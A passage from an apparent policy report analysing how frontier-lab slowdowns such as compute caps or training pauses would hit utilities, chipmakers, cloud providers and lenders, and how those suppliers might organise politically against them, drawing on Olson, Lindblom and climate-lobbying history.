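Even demand counted as "contracted" varies in how binding it is. AEP's Texas utility had letters of agreement for about 45 GW in the summer, roughly two-thirds of what AEP as a whole then counted as contracted. On an earlier call, AEP's managers described such letters as preliminary and service agreements as more binding (transcript in StatementDog's *美國電力 (AEP) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). About 40 GW of the Texas demand is going through a new process in which ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, studies many requests together. ERCOT expects to tell these customers in April 2027 how quickly they could start drawing power, and they will then decide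 whether to go ahead.

Developers have put up about $2 billion of security, or $50 million per GW. That is about 0.125% of the $40 billion per GW that Nvidia could earn from its newest systems, and a developer could easily afford to lose it.

AEP's contracts elsewhere are firmer. In May, MarketBeat reported that take-or-pay agreements covered "substantially all" of the demand AEP had just added in PJM's region. Most of the increase to 84 GW in October came from SB Energy's 10.4 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's leases there, but they cover only about 4.25 GW of computing capacity, so SB Energy will need other tenants or more orders from OpenAI to use the rest.

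OpenAI also accounts for nearly a fifth of Southern's contracted demand, through a 3.2 GW data center near Savannah. Lutz (2026) reports in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that the contract includes 1 GW of flexible demand, which OpenAI can be required to give up when the grid is under most strain. Southern may therefore need fewer plants that run only a few hours a year.

### One project in several forecasts

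A company that wants to build one data center may ask several utilities for power and choose the site that can connect soonest. If it asks for 1 GW each in Ohio, Georgia and Texas, the three utilities' request lists grow by 3 GW, but the company will use at most 1 GW. Different companies can also create duplicates, such as when three developers each request 1 GW in the hope of signing the same cloud company as a tenant.

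Even if each utility is right to take its request seriously, the total can be far too high. Utilities also label expected demand differently. Exelon bases a $41.7 billion plan partly on about 11 GW of "high-probability" data center demand, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026). Adding those 11 GW to AEP's contracts and Duke's pipeline would not produce a meaningful national forecast.

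Ohio provides some evidence of how much demand falls when requests become more expensive. After the state approved stricter terms for data centers in July 2025, requests to AEP's utility there fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing projects were probably speculative or duplicates, but others may have moved to states with easier terms.

Regulators are trying to find duplicate requests earlier. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state. In July 2026, PJM's board approved a registry of large customers and rules requiring utilities to report certain requests, though the plan still needed federal approval, according to AEP's filing. A registry that covers only PJM's region would not show that a project in Ohio has also applied in Georgia.

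### Tariffs for very large customers

Many utilities now have special tariffs (published prices and terms) for very large customers. These can require a minimum payment, which works much like a take-or-pay contract, collateral the utility can claim if the customer can't pay, and an exit fee that makes leaving early expensive. AEP has proposed contracts of up to 20 years with minimums of up to 80–90% of the reserved amount. It asks for an investment-grade credit rating, a parent company's guarantee or other credit support, which a young AI lab may have to get from someone else.

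Ohio's 2025 tariff requires new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserved, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. They must also show they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

In a simplified example, a data center reserves 1,000 megawatts, and the utility builds lines and substations that cost $100 million a year. Demand is lower than expected, and the data center uses only 400 megawatts. If it paid only for what it used, it would cover $40 million a year, leaving a gap of $60 million. If it had to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, it would cover $85 million, and the gap would be $15 million.

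If it instead closes after eight years of a 12-year contract, an exit fee equal to the remaining minimum payments would bring in $340 million, but the utility could still have decades of equipment costs to recover. If the customer is bankrupt, the utility may get only the collateral, and $100 million of collateral would cover one year of minimum payments.

The state commission decides who pays any remaining cost. It can let the utility raise other customers' bills or make shareholders absorb the cost. AEP recorded a $31 million loss in early 2026 because it expected Texas regulators to disallow part of the cost of a closed power plant, but this was only about 2% of its profit for the half-year. In the 1980s, regulators disallowed billions of dollars that utilities had spent on nuclear plants, after demand had grown more slowly than forecast.

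The Ohio tariff mainly protects against the cost of unused lines, because the utility there doesn't build power plants. In Virginia, Dominion Energy builds both lines and power plants, and it serves the world's largest concentration of data centers. The state commission approved a tariff in November 2025 that takes effect in 2027. It requires large customers to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their reserved share of the lines, but at least 60% of their share of the power plants. If a data center stopped using power altogether, others would have to cover up to 40% of its generation costs, unless Dominion could sell the power elsewhere.

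Utilities usually spread transmission costs over all their customers, but in August 2026 Virginia's commission told Dominion to charge some of them directly to the data centers that need the transmission. DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*, reports that the commission may consider extending this to equipment further from the site.

### Plants that outlast the contracts

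A gas plant can run for 40 years, so even a well-protected utility may have most of a plant's life left when its customer's contract ends. In 2025, Louisiana approved three gas plants that Entergy would build to supply a Meta data center under a 15-year contract. Entergy has since signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply ten new plants in the state (Martucci (2026), in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*). Those contracts are also long, and they would still bind Entergy if a lab's plans changed.

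New plants have also become expensive. An AEP utility plans to spend $17 billion on about 3 GW of gas generation, or nearly $6 billion per GW, according to Enerdata's *AEP will invest USD17bn in 3 GW gas-fired projects* (2026). AEP has secured 13 GW of gas turbines, which its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, calls "a scarce resource" (Howland, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*, 2026). If one data center is canceled, AEP can probably use the turbines elsewhere or sell them at a good price, but in a general slump many utilities would be trying to do the same.

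The turbine makers, chiefly GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, would lose less from a short slowdown. They have years of orders and take deposits, and they also sell to utilities that are replacing coal plants or supplying growing cities. They would lose more from a long slump just after they had expanded their factories.

Whether a power asset becomes stranded depends heavily on its type and location. A gas plant on a large grid can supply any customer on that grid and may replace an older plant. A substation built for one campus is of little use without it, and there is unlikely to be another use for 10 GW in rural Pike County.

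A utility can sometimes recover its investment in a plant even if the plant later looks like a mistake. In May 2026, AEP's Virginia utility issued 20-year bonds, including $1.2 billion for its investment in two existing coal plants. Customers repay the bonds through a charge on their bills. AEP gets its capital back at once and stops earning a return on it, and customers usually save money because the interest rate on the bonds is lower than the return shareholders expect. The same method could pay for a gas plant that no data center wanted, if the commission and state law allowed it.

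### What utilities would defend

In a slowdown, a regulated utility would mainly want to protect its investment plan. It sells the same electricity for training as for inference, so slowing capability development might not affect it. A halt to data center construction would threaten the plan, because the utility can't earn a return on lines and plants it no longer has a reason to build.

Even then, other customers could fill part of the gap. *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* (Swartz, 2026) reports that by July 2026, customers had already claimed all the new capacity Georgia Power had said it needed less than a year earlier. A utility with a waiting list could lose some projects and still build everything it had planned. It could also argue for much of the same spending for other reasons, such as replacing old equipment or serving new factories and a growing population.

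Utility executives had been promoting their data center pipelines, but they began to change their argument in November 2026, after an election in which data centers and power bills were major issues. Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*, found them stressing the variety of customers behind their growth and their concern about affordable bills. Yet Duke kept its plan, and Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, told investors he felt "pretty confident about what we have in place". In Georgia, Democrats won a majority on the commission that regulates Southern's largest utility, which could lead to disputes over bills and clean energy (Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*).

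Utilities can also present data centers as a benefit to households. Womack has argued that more deals could help keep Georgia Power's rates flat, because large customers share the fixed costs of the grid. This argument depends on data centers paying more than it costs to serve them, which tariffs like Ohio's make more likely. If data centers left after the utility had built for them, the remaining customers might have to pay more, and the utility could use that prospect to argue against a slowdown.

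Independent producers would be less protected than regulated utilities. A fall in AI demand could lower the price of all the power they had not already sold under long-term contracts, and they could not recover the loss from customers through regulated rates.

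## What each kind of slowdown would cost each supplier

A supplier's loss from a slowdown depends on how much it earns from frontier labs, how much those labs cut demand, and how much of the cut its contracts cover. It also depends on the type of company, because a measure that barely reduces a cloud company's rental income could halve a chipmaker's sales.

### A simple exposure model

The basic calculation is:

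lost revenue = total revenue × share from labs × cut in the labs' demand × part of the cut without contract protection

Write-downs and payments on guarantees would add to these costs. A company takes a write-down when it lowers the value of an asset in its accounts, for example because its chips can no longer earn back their cost.

The table applies the formula to two invented companies. The labs cut their demand by 30%, and take-or-pay contracts cover half of the cut. Neither company saves any costs, so all the lost revenue comes out of profit.

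| | Invented diversified cloud | Invented neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Profit before the slowdown | 40 | 10 |
| Share of revenue from labs | 10% | 70% |
| Lost revenue | 100 × 10% × 30% × 50% = 1.5 | 100 × 70% × 30% × 50% = 10.5 |
| Profit after the slowdown | 38.5 | −0.5 |

The neocloud loses seven times as much as the diversified cloud because it depends on the labs seven times as much. Its thin profit matters just as much, since the diversified cloud could lose the same 10.5 and still earn 29.5. If each company also wrote down its chips by 5, the cloud's profit would fall to 33.5 and the neocloud's loss would grow to 5.5. A write-down takes no cash out of a company, but it can make lenders less willing to refinance the company's debt. Paying out on a guarantee does take cash, which is a risk mainly for Nvidia.

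Contracts protect suppliers only until they end, after which the same 30% cut costs the cloud 3 and the neocloud 21. The protection also depends on the lab's ability to pay. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the lab had about $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, roughly twice what it owes suppliers over the following year. Its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Its suppliers therefore have good protection for a year or two, but much less for the late 2020s, when its payments are due to rise.

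The formula leaves out prices, which can fall for every supplier at once. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information, reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within a few weeks in late 2026. If the invented neocloud had to find new tenants for capacity that used to earn 30, a 35% fall in rents would cost it 10.5, as much as the labs' cutback.

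The report attributes the fall in rents partly to new US export controls, which left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market. The controls in effect removed some buyers, and rents fell even for sellers who had never dealt with those buyers. A compute cap on frontier labs could lower rents in the same way on a larger scale.

### Why slower growth hurts chipmakers

A cloud company collects rent on all the chips it has installed. A chipmaker earns mainly from the chips its customers add, so its sales depend on how fast the number of installed chips grows.

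Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power. Buyers order 100 more units if the total doubles in a year, but only 50 if it grows by half. A chipmaker that expected the total to double would then sell half as much as it expected, even though the world's computing power still grew by 50%.

If growth continues at 50% a year, orders recover to 75 units in the second year and 112.5 in the third, more than the 100 the chipmaker expected to sell in the first. But if it had planned for the total to keep doubling, it would have prepared to sell 400 in the third year, and it might still owe its suppliers for the parts it no longer needs. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments, so it has reason to worry about this even if its sales never fall.

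Real growth has been faster than in this example. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Total installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). At that rate, 100 installed units become 260 in a year, so buyers order 160. If the total grew to only 180, orders would halve to 80.

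Frontier labs account for much, but not all, of this growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceX's lab used at the end of 2025. The median estimates add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five labs' share is about 36%.

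The five labs' share of new orders is probably higher, because some of them are growing faster than everyone else. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If all five labs tripled their compute while the world total grew from 100 units to 260, they would go from 36 units to 108 and buy 72 of the 160 new units, or 45%. A compute cap that froze the labs at their current size would eliminate those orders unless someone else bought the chips. This is a rough estimate, since the five labs don't all grow at the same rate.

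Replacement demand reduces the percentage fall in orders. If customers in the first example also replace 20 old units a year, orders fall from 120 to 70, or by 42% instead of 50%. But a slowdown could change when customers choose to replace their chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an operator with a limited power supply that replaces an old chip when a new one would earn more per watt. Nvidia's Rubin chips can move about 2.2 times as much data per watt as its H100s, and the rate at which a chip moves data largely determines how fast it can run a model.

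Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old chip costs 5 to run per unit of output. A new one costs 10 per unit, including its purchase price, but produces 2.2 units from the electricity the old chip needs for one. If customers pay 20 per unit, the old chip earns 15 from that electricity and the new one earns 22, so the operator replaces the old one. At 12 per unit, the old chip earns 7 and the new one 4.4, so the operator keeps the old one. A compute cap that lowered the price of computing could therefore reduce replacement orders too, whereas a construction halt that raised the price could increase them.

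A chip shortage can also protect chipmakers from a modest fall in demand, because other buyers are waiting. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models process) seemed to be growing much faster than supply. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut rents for small clusters but said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. He has a financial interest in that claim because he rents out such clusters. Still, chipmakers would be taking a risk if they counted on a waiting list in 2027.

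If chip suppliers had to lower their prices, their profits would fall by a larger percentage than their sales, because the chips would still cost the same to make. 财联社 cites an estimate by the bank Mizuho that cutting Nvidia's prices by 4–13% would reduce its earnings per share in fiscal 2029 by about 6–18%.

### How labs divide their compute

The effect of a training pause depends on how much compute the labs use for training. They rarely publish this, so most of the evidence comes from leaked figures and company accounts.

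| Lab and period | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% ($4.1 billion) | About 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 73–80% | About 20–27% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI, which derived Anthropic's inference spending from its reported profit margin. The range for 2026 combines Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for Anthropic's spending on serving customers with two different totals for its compute costs. Inference seems to have become a larger share of compute at OpenAI and a smaller share at Anthropic. OpenAI serves around a billion people and now uses as much compute for them as for research. Anthropic's spending on inference has grown, but spending on research and training has grown much faster.

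Before a lab trains the model it will release, it runs many smaller experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this research costs more than the final training run. Their new evidence came from the stock market listings of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, and earlier estimates for OpenAI showed the same pattern.

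How much compute a training pause would free therefore depends heavily on what it bans. Based on OpenAI's 2025 split, a ban on final training runs alone would free less than a quarter of its compute, while a ban on all research and training would free half. For Anthropic, based on the first half of 2026, the figures would be less than 40% and 73–80%. If the labs left half their compute idle and contracts covered half of that cut, the hypothetical neocloud would lose 17.5 in revenue, leaving it with a loss of 7.5.

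The chips need not stand idle, however, because many can both train models and run them for customers. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer use, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But a lab may not be able to switch all the chips it uses from one task to the other. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs a lab's models for its own cloud customers, the lab may have no control over the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

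### The four kinds of slowdown compared

The assumptions in the next table are that each measure covers all frontier labs and lasts at least two years, and that the compute cap freezes each lab's total compute at about today's level.

| Supplier | Capability pacing | Training pause | Compute cap | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Little effect, or a delay in orders | Loss | Large loss | Loss, partly offset by replacement orders |
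| Hyperscalers | Little effect | Small loss at first, larger as contracts end | Loss of future contracts | Loss on undelivered capacity, possible gain on existing capacity |
| Oracle and neoclouds | Little effect if they can refinance | Loss | Large loss | Large loss on undelivered capacity, possible gain on existing capacity |
| Developers of unfinished sites and their lenders | Little effect | Loss | Large loss | Large loss |
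| Lenders to finished data centers | Little effect | Little effect at first | Loss when leases end | Possible gain |
| Regulated utilities | Little effect | Little effect | Loss if other customers don't fill the gap | Loss |
| Independent power producers | Little effect | Small loss | Loss | Loss |

A compute cap comes closest to uniting the suppliers because every group would lose something, though at different times. Chipmakers would see orders fall within months, while a lender with a 15-year lease from a financially healthy tenant might see no effect until the 2030s.

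A halt to data center construction would help some suppliers and hurt others. Owners of existing data centers would face less competition and could charge more. A neocloud could earn more from the chips it already rents out but lose the contracts it needs new data centers to fulfill. CoreWeave would probably be worse off overall, because it has borrowed to build data centers for such contracts.

Chipmakers would lose too, because new chips need data centers to house them. 财联社 cites construction bottlenecks as one reason AI companies' demand for Nvidia's chips has cooled. Bottlenecks could explain why servers remain unsold, but they would not readily explain falling chip rents, because a shortage of buildings should make installed chips more valuable. The export controls and higher financing costs are more likely to have pushed rents down.

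### Would capability pacing reduce chip orders?

The "little effect" entries for capability pacing depend on the disputed claim that labs would buy as many chips as before but use them differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how the lab allocates compute, supports the second part of this claim, saying the numbers would probably shift if labs coordinated on pacing.

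To see how much compute would need a new use, we need to know how research compute affects progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a lab halves its research compute and changes nothing else, progress slows by only 27%, because 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. To halve the rate of progress, it would have to cut research compute by 79%. If AI agents doubled the available labor, the lab would have to cut research compute by 57% to keep progress at its old pace. The exponents are uncertain, but any pacing rule that works mainly by limiting research compute would have to free a lot of it.

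Safety research could absorb some of the freed capacity. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety work would have to grow ninefold to use more than half of the lab's research compute, so most of the freed capacity would probably go to customers.

Based on its 2025 split between research and inference, OpenAI would need to increase its inference by about 80% to fill the gap left by a 79% cut in research compute. Anthropic would need three to four times as much inference as in the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and if its inference grew at that rate, it would fill the gap in three or four quarters. Until then, it would need few new chips. Pacing would therefore delay chip orders by most of a year, and because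 of the growth effect, that delay would hurt chipmakers significantly.

Better efficiency could make the delay longer. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore did nearly 1.8 times as much work, so customers could increase their use by almost 80% before anyone had to buy another chip. But if pacing also slowed the research behind these gains, labs would need more chips for the same work. Matsuoka estimates that for planned data centers to pay off, token demand has to grow about 1.9 times a year if efficiency improves by 30% a year, but only 1.6 times if it improves by 15%.

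The argument against the claim is that slower progress would lead investors to expect less revenue and finance fewer data centers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Investors are paying for more growth of this kind. A fairly small change in expectations can also lead an owner to cancel a whole project. If a data center costs $100 million and its owner expects to earn $120 million from it, the project makes sense. If slower progress lowers the expected earnings by 20%, to $96 million, the project would lose money, so the owner orders no chips at all rather than 20% fewer.

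Some evidence suggests that revenue depends on having the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker compared with OpenAI's. He also reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. But both points concern a lab that falls behind. If all the labs slowed down together, their ranking could stay the same and customers would have no new reason to switch.

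Developers outside the agreement could still catch up. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a lead this small would make it hard for a lab to keep a market advantage if its models' capabilities stayed fixed. Customers who switched to cheap open models would still need chips to run them, but a frontier lab that lost these customers might struggle to pay for the capacity it had ordered. Pacing that left out open-weight developers would therefore be worse for the labs' landlords and lenders than for Nvidia.

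It is much harder to tell whether total demand would keep growing if every model improved more slowly. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900% for Anthropic, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that growth may have come from customers finding uses for AI that didn't depend on better models. But the models also improved a great deal that year, and the figure doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

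*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's example that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. If so, the strongest labs could keep ordering compute for a while even if investors became more cautious, though weaker borrowers would have less time. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) finds that real profits support the leading chip companies' share prices, while speculative data center projects and privately owned labs depend more on hopes for the distant future. Lower expectations would probably hurt those projects and labs first, then reach the chipmakers through canceled orders.

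The claim that pacing need not reduce chip purchases is right that pacing doesn't require buying fewer chips, but on this evidence it is too confident that purchases would hold up. A delay of a few months might barely affect Nvidia's sales. Pacing strict enough to halve the rate of progress would probably cause a dip in orders, even if demand for AI kept growing. Whether the dip became a lasting loss would depend on how quickly customers took up the extra inference capacity.

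### When one lab slows and a rival takes its capacity

If only one lab slows down, other labs may want the chips it no longer needs. Parekh reports a similar case from November 2026, when Anthropic, though not slowing down, returned chips to SpaceX under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX then cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to $10–12.

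Suppose a lab has been renting chips from a cloud company for 100 a year, and a rival takes them over for 75. The cloud company loses 25 a year instead of 100, and the rival gets computing power at a discount. The rival's customers may gain too, if it lowers its prices. The chipmaker loses an order if the rival would otherwise have bought new chips, but loses nothing if the rival would only have joined a waiting list. Another cloud company that had hoped to supply the rival loses a contract.

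Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab that slows down would bear the loss of 25 itself, because it would still pay its supplier 100. It could sublet the chips if its contract allowed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI companies that are already trying to sublet. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one well-known startup has begun reselling computing power even though its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. The supplier still gets its full rent, but its customer now competes with it for new tenants, often at a lower price. A neocloud with contracts up for renewal that year would face this competition even if it had never rented chips to either lab.

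## How a financial stake can become political power

A supplier that would lose billions from a compute cap has a reason to oppose one, but it may still do nothing. It may hope that another company will pay for a campaign against the cap, or expect the government to reject the cap anyway. Economists and political scientists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly in other industries.

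### Why a few large firms organize more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because everyone in the group benefits if a campaign succeeds, including those who gave nothing, and one person's contribution rarely decides the outcome. Elinor Ostrom quotes his conclusion that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or has some special means of making members contribute.

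Suppose a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating a compute cap by one percentage point. A chipmaker that would lose $100 billion under the cap gains $1 billion on average from the campaign, so it would pay for the campaign on its own. A maker of cooling equipment that would lose $2 billion gains only $20 million on average, so it wouldn't fund the campaign by itself, but it would benefit if the chipmaker did.

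Suppose that each of 130 million households values the cap at $1,000. Together they would gain $130 billion, more than the two companies would lose. But a campaign that raised the cap's chances by one percentage point would be worth only $10 to each household, and no household would spend $50 million to gain $10. If each gave $1, they could outspend the chipmaker, but any one household could keep its dollar without changing the result.

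Olson restated the argument in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), which gives two conditions that make joint action possible. One is a small number of members. The other is "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations, for example, offer publications and insurance only to members. The member with the most at stake often contributes a disproportionate share, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

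The suppliers of frontier labs meet the first condition much better than the public does, since a handful of companies hold much of the money at risk. Nvidia might well oppose a compute cap even alone. Its smaller suppliers and customers could then stay silent, either because they didn't mind the cap or because Nvidia was already campaigning against it. A lone campaign by Nvidia would therefore be weak evidence of whether the others shared its interest.

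Olson's theory also assumes that a group's members share an interest. It explains why ten companies that all want to stop a compute cap can organize, but the owner of a finished data center may have little reason to join them against a construction halt that would raise the rent it can charge.

### How business can influence a government without asking

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, described another source of influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire, but voters blame the government if jobs disappear. Officials therefore try to keep companies willing to invest. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom as saying that an official who grants business a privileged position "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

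Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that many reforms automatically bring a punishment of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Companies don't have to coordinate for this to happen. If a tax makes a factory unprofitable, its owner closes it to save money, and the closure discourages other governments from passing the same tax.

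These arguments correspond to two kinds of power. Instrumental power is influence that a firm gains by acting, for example through lobbying, donations or access to officials. Structural power is influence that a firm has because governments depend on its investment, whether or not it lobbies. Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, draw the same distinction and assume that both kinds of power grow with the value of a firm's assets. (The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" more broadly, for the ability to shape the conditions under which others operate. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies that meaning to control over AI finance, chips and cloud platforms.)

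Suppose a senator drafts a bill to cap how much compute each frontier lab can use. If Nvidia's lobbyists persuade the committee to exempt inference, or a cloud company pays for advertisements against the bill, those companies are using instrumental power. If the Treasury estimates that the bill would reduce growth by half a percentage point in an election year, and the senator drops it before any supplier lobbies against it, the suppliers have benefited from structural power.

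Structural power should work best against a construction halt or a compute cap, because both directly reduce investment. It should be much weaker against capability pacing if the labs keep buying chips. It is also weaker against a lab that slows down on its own, since a lab doesn't have to win elections.

Structural power can influence a government only if the government expects the damage, and even then it may go ahead. Blokland's main example is the car factory that Tesla built in the German state of Brandenburg. The state's leaders courted Elon Musk and helped make way for the plant, which required rezoning land, clearing a forest and moving a railway station. But environmental reviews still took place and residents still raised objections, and the plant opened about eight months later than planned.

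According to McNaugher's critical review, Lindblom proposed that governments weaken the business veto by guaranteeing companies' profits in exchange for limits on their autonomy, as he believed they already did with defense contractors. Regulated utilities have a similar bargain with their state commissions. A government that wanted a compute cap could likewise offer to pay for some of the idle capacity, though at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, this would be an expensive way to win the suppliers' support.

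### Who fights hardest

Colgan and colleagues explain climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that contribute to climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that lose value as the climate changes, such as coastal property. Climate policy would reduce the value of the first group's assets. The contest becomes "existential" when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. By contrast, falling wages or a new tariff may cause a bitter dispute, but the people affected can usually adjust.

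How hard an owner fights a policy also depends on how easily it can sell the asset or put it to another use. An investment fund can sell its oil shares in a day, while an oil company has its money in reserves, refineries and drilling equipment that have few other uses. Colgan and colleagues expect owners who can't easily do either to be the most committed opponents.

The asset theory ranks AI suppliers differently from Olson's theory. A strict compute cap would probably cost Nvidia more money than anyone else, so Olson would expect it to lead the opposition. But Nvidia and Microsoft would survive a cap, while CoreWeave might not, because it has heavy debts and little other business. On the asset theory, CoreWeave should therefore fight hardest, although a company in its position has little money to spare for a campaign. Under a construction halt, the companies at risk of failing would mainly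 be developers with half-built sites.

The theory is less reliable at predicting who would support a slowdown. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that owners of assets vulnerable to climate change have rarely mobilized as expected. Banks and insurers have kept financing fossil fuels and left decarbonization initiatives, and few ski resorts have become centers of climate activism. Owners of finished data centers could gain from a construction halt, but this record suggests they wouldn't necessarily campaign for one.

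### Chips are not oil fields

An AI chip loses most of its value within a few years, while an oil field or a power plant can earn money for decades. Suppose one company pays $10 billion for chips and writes them off evenly over five years, and another pays $10 billion for a power plant and writes it off evenly over 40. If the government announces a measure that will make both worthless in four years, the plant's owner has far more reason to fight it, because the plant would still have been worth $9 billion by then and the chips only $2 billion.

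A sudden, temporary measure has the opposite effect. If both assets stand idle for two years, the chips lose two-fifths of their useful life, or $4 billion, and the plant loses a twentieth, or $0.5 billion. The chips' owner also can't wait for better times as an oil company can by leaving its oil in the ground. Chip owners are therefore likely to object most to sudden measures, and a government could reduce their opposition by announcing a cap several years ahead.

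Advance notice would help chipmakers much less, because they depend on future sales. They could use the time to reduce their supply commitments, but their share prices would probably fall at once. The owners of the buildings, substations and gas plants that house and power the chips are in nearly the same position as a coal plant's owner.

Old chips have also held their value better than their accounting lives suggest, at least while computing power was scarce. Capability pacing and a training pause leave customers free to use the same chips for inference, whereas a climate policy that aims to end the use of coal leaves a coal mine with nothing to sell. Only a strict compute cap or a long construction halt comes close to the existential conflict that Colgan and colleagues describe.

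The analogy holds better for how power accumulates. If a policy reduces the value of an industry's assets, their owners have less to spend on defeating the next policy, but if the policy fails, the industry keeps growing. With each year that passes without a compute cap, more companies and lenders therefore have something to lose from one. But chips wear out quickly, so much of that stake would disappear within a few years if investors stopped replacing them.

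### The Global Climate Coalition

The fossil fuel industry formed something close to a bloc in 1989, when companies and trade associations in the United States founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. The coalition included fossil fuel producers, such as Exxon, Shell and the coal industry, and large users, such as carmakers, electric utilities and railroads. These companies did business with one another and already belonged to trade associations, which made organizing much easier.

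The Coalition questioned the evidence for human-caused warming, sent representatives to the United Nations negotiations and warned of heavy costs to the American economy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no new commitments for developing countries. The Coalition had won over senators from both parties with its economic argument, though labor unions also contributed to the vote because they feared losing jobs to countries without emissions limits.

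The Coalition's members then began to leave. BP and DuPont had left by the end of 1997, and Shell followed in 1998. Ford left in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and the utility group Southern Company left in the first months of 2000. The scientific evidence had become stronger, environmental groups were criticizing members by name, and some of the companies had started to invest in cleaner products. The Coalition reorganized as a group of trade associations and closed in 2002, a year after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which the Coalition had spent years fighting.

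The departures show that a coalition can break up when its members' prospects diverge, but they came too late to save the Kyoto Protocol in the United States. After leaving, the carmakers and Texaco still belonged to other trade associations that opposed it. An AI supplier that publicly left a coalition against a compute cap might similarly rely on an industry association to lobby against the cap.

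The Coalition's history also raises a problem for the asset theory. Colgan and colleagues suggest that fossil fuel companies relied on their structural power at first and began to mobilize actively in about the late 1990s. But the Coalition was lobbying years earlier, when emissions limits were only proposed. AI suppliers might also mobilize before they face a serious threat.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

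DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable science showed they were harmful. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further limits on behalf of producers and users.

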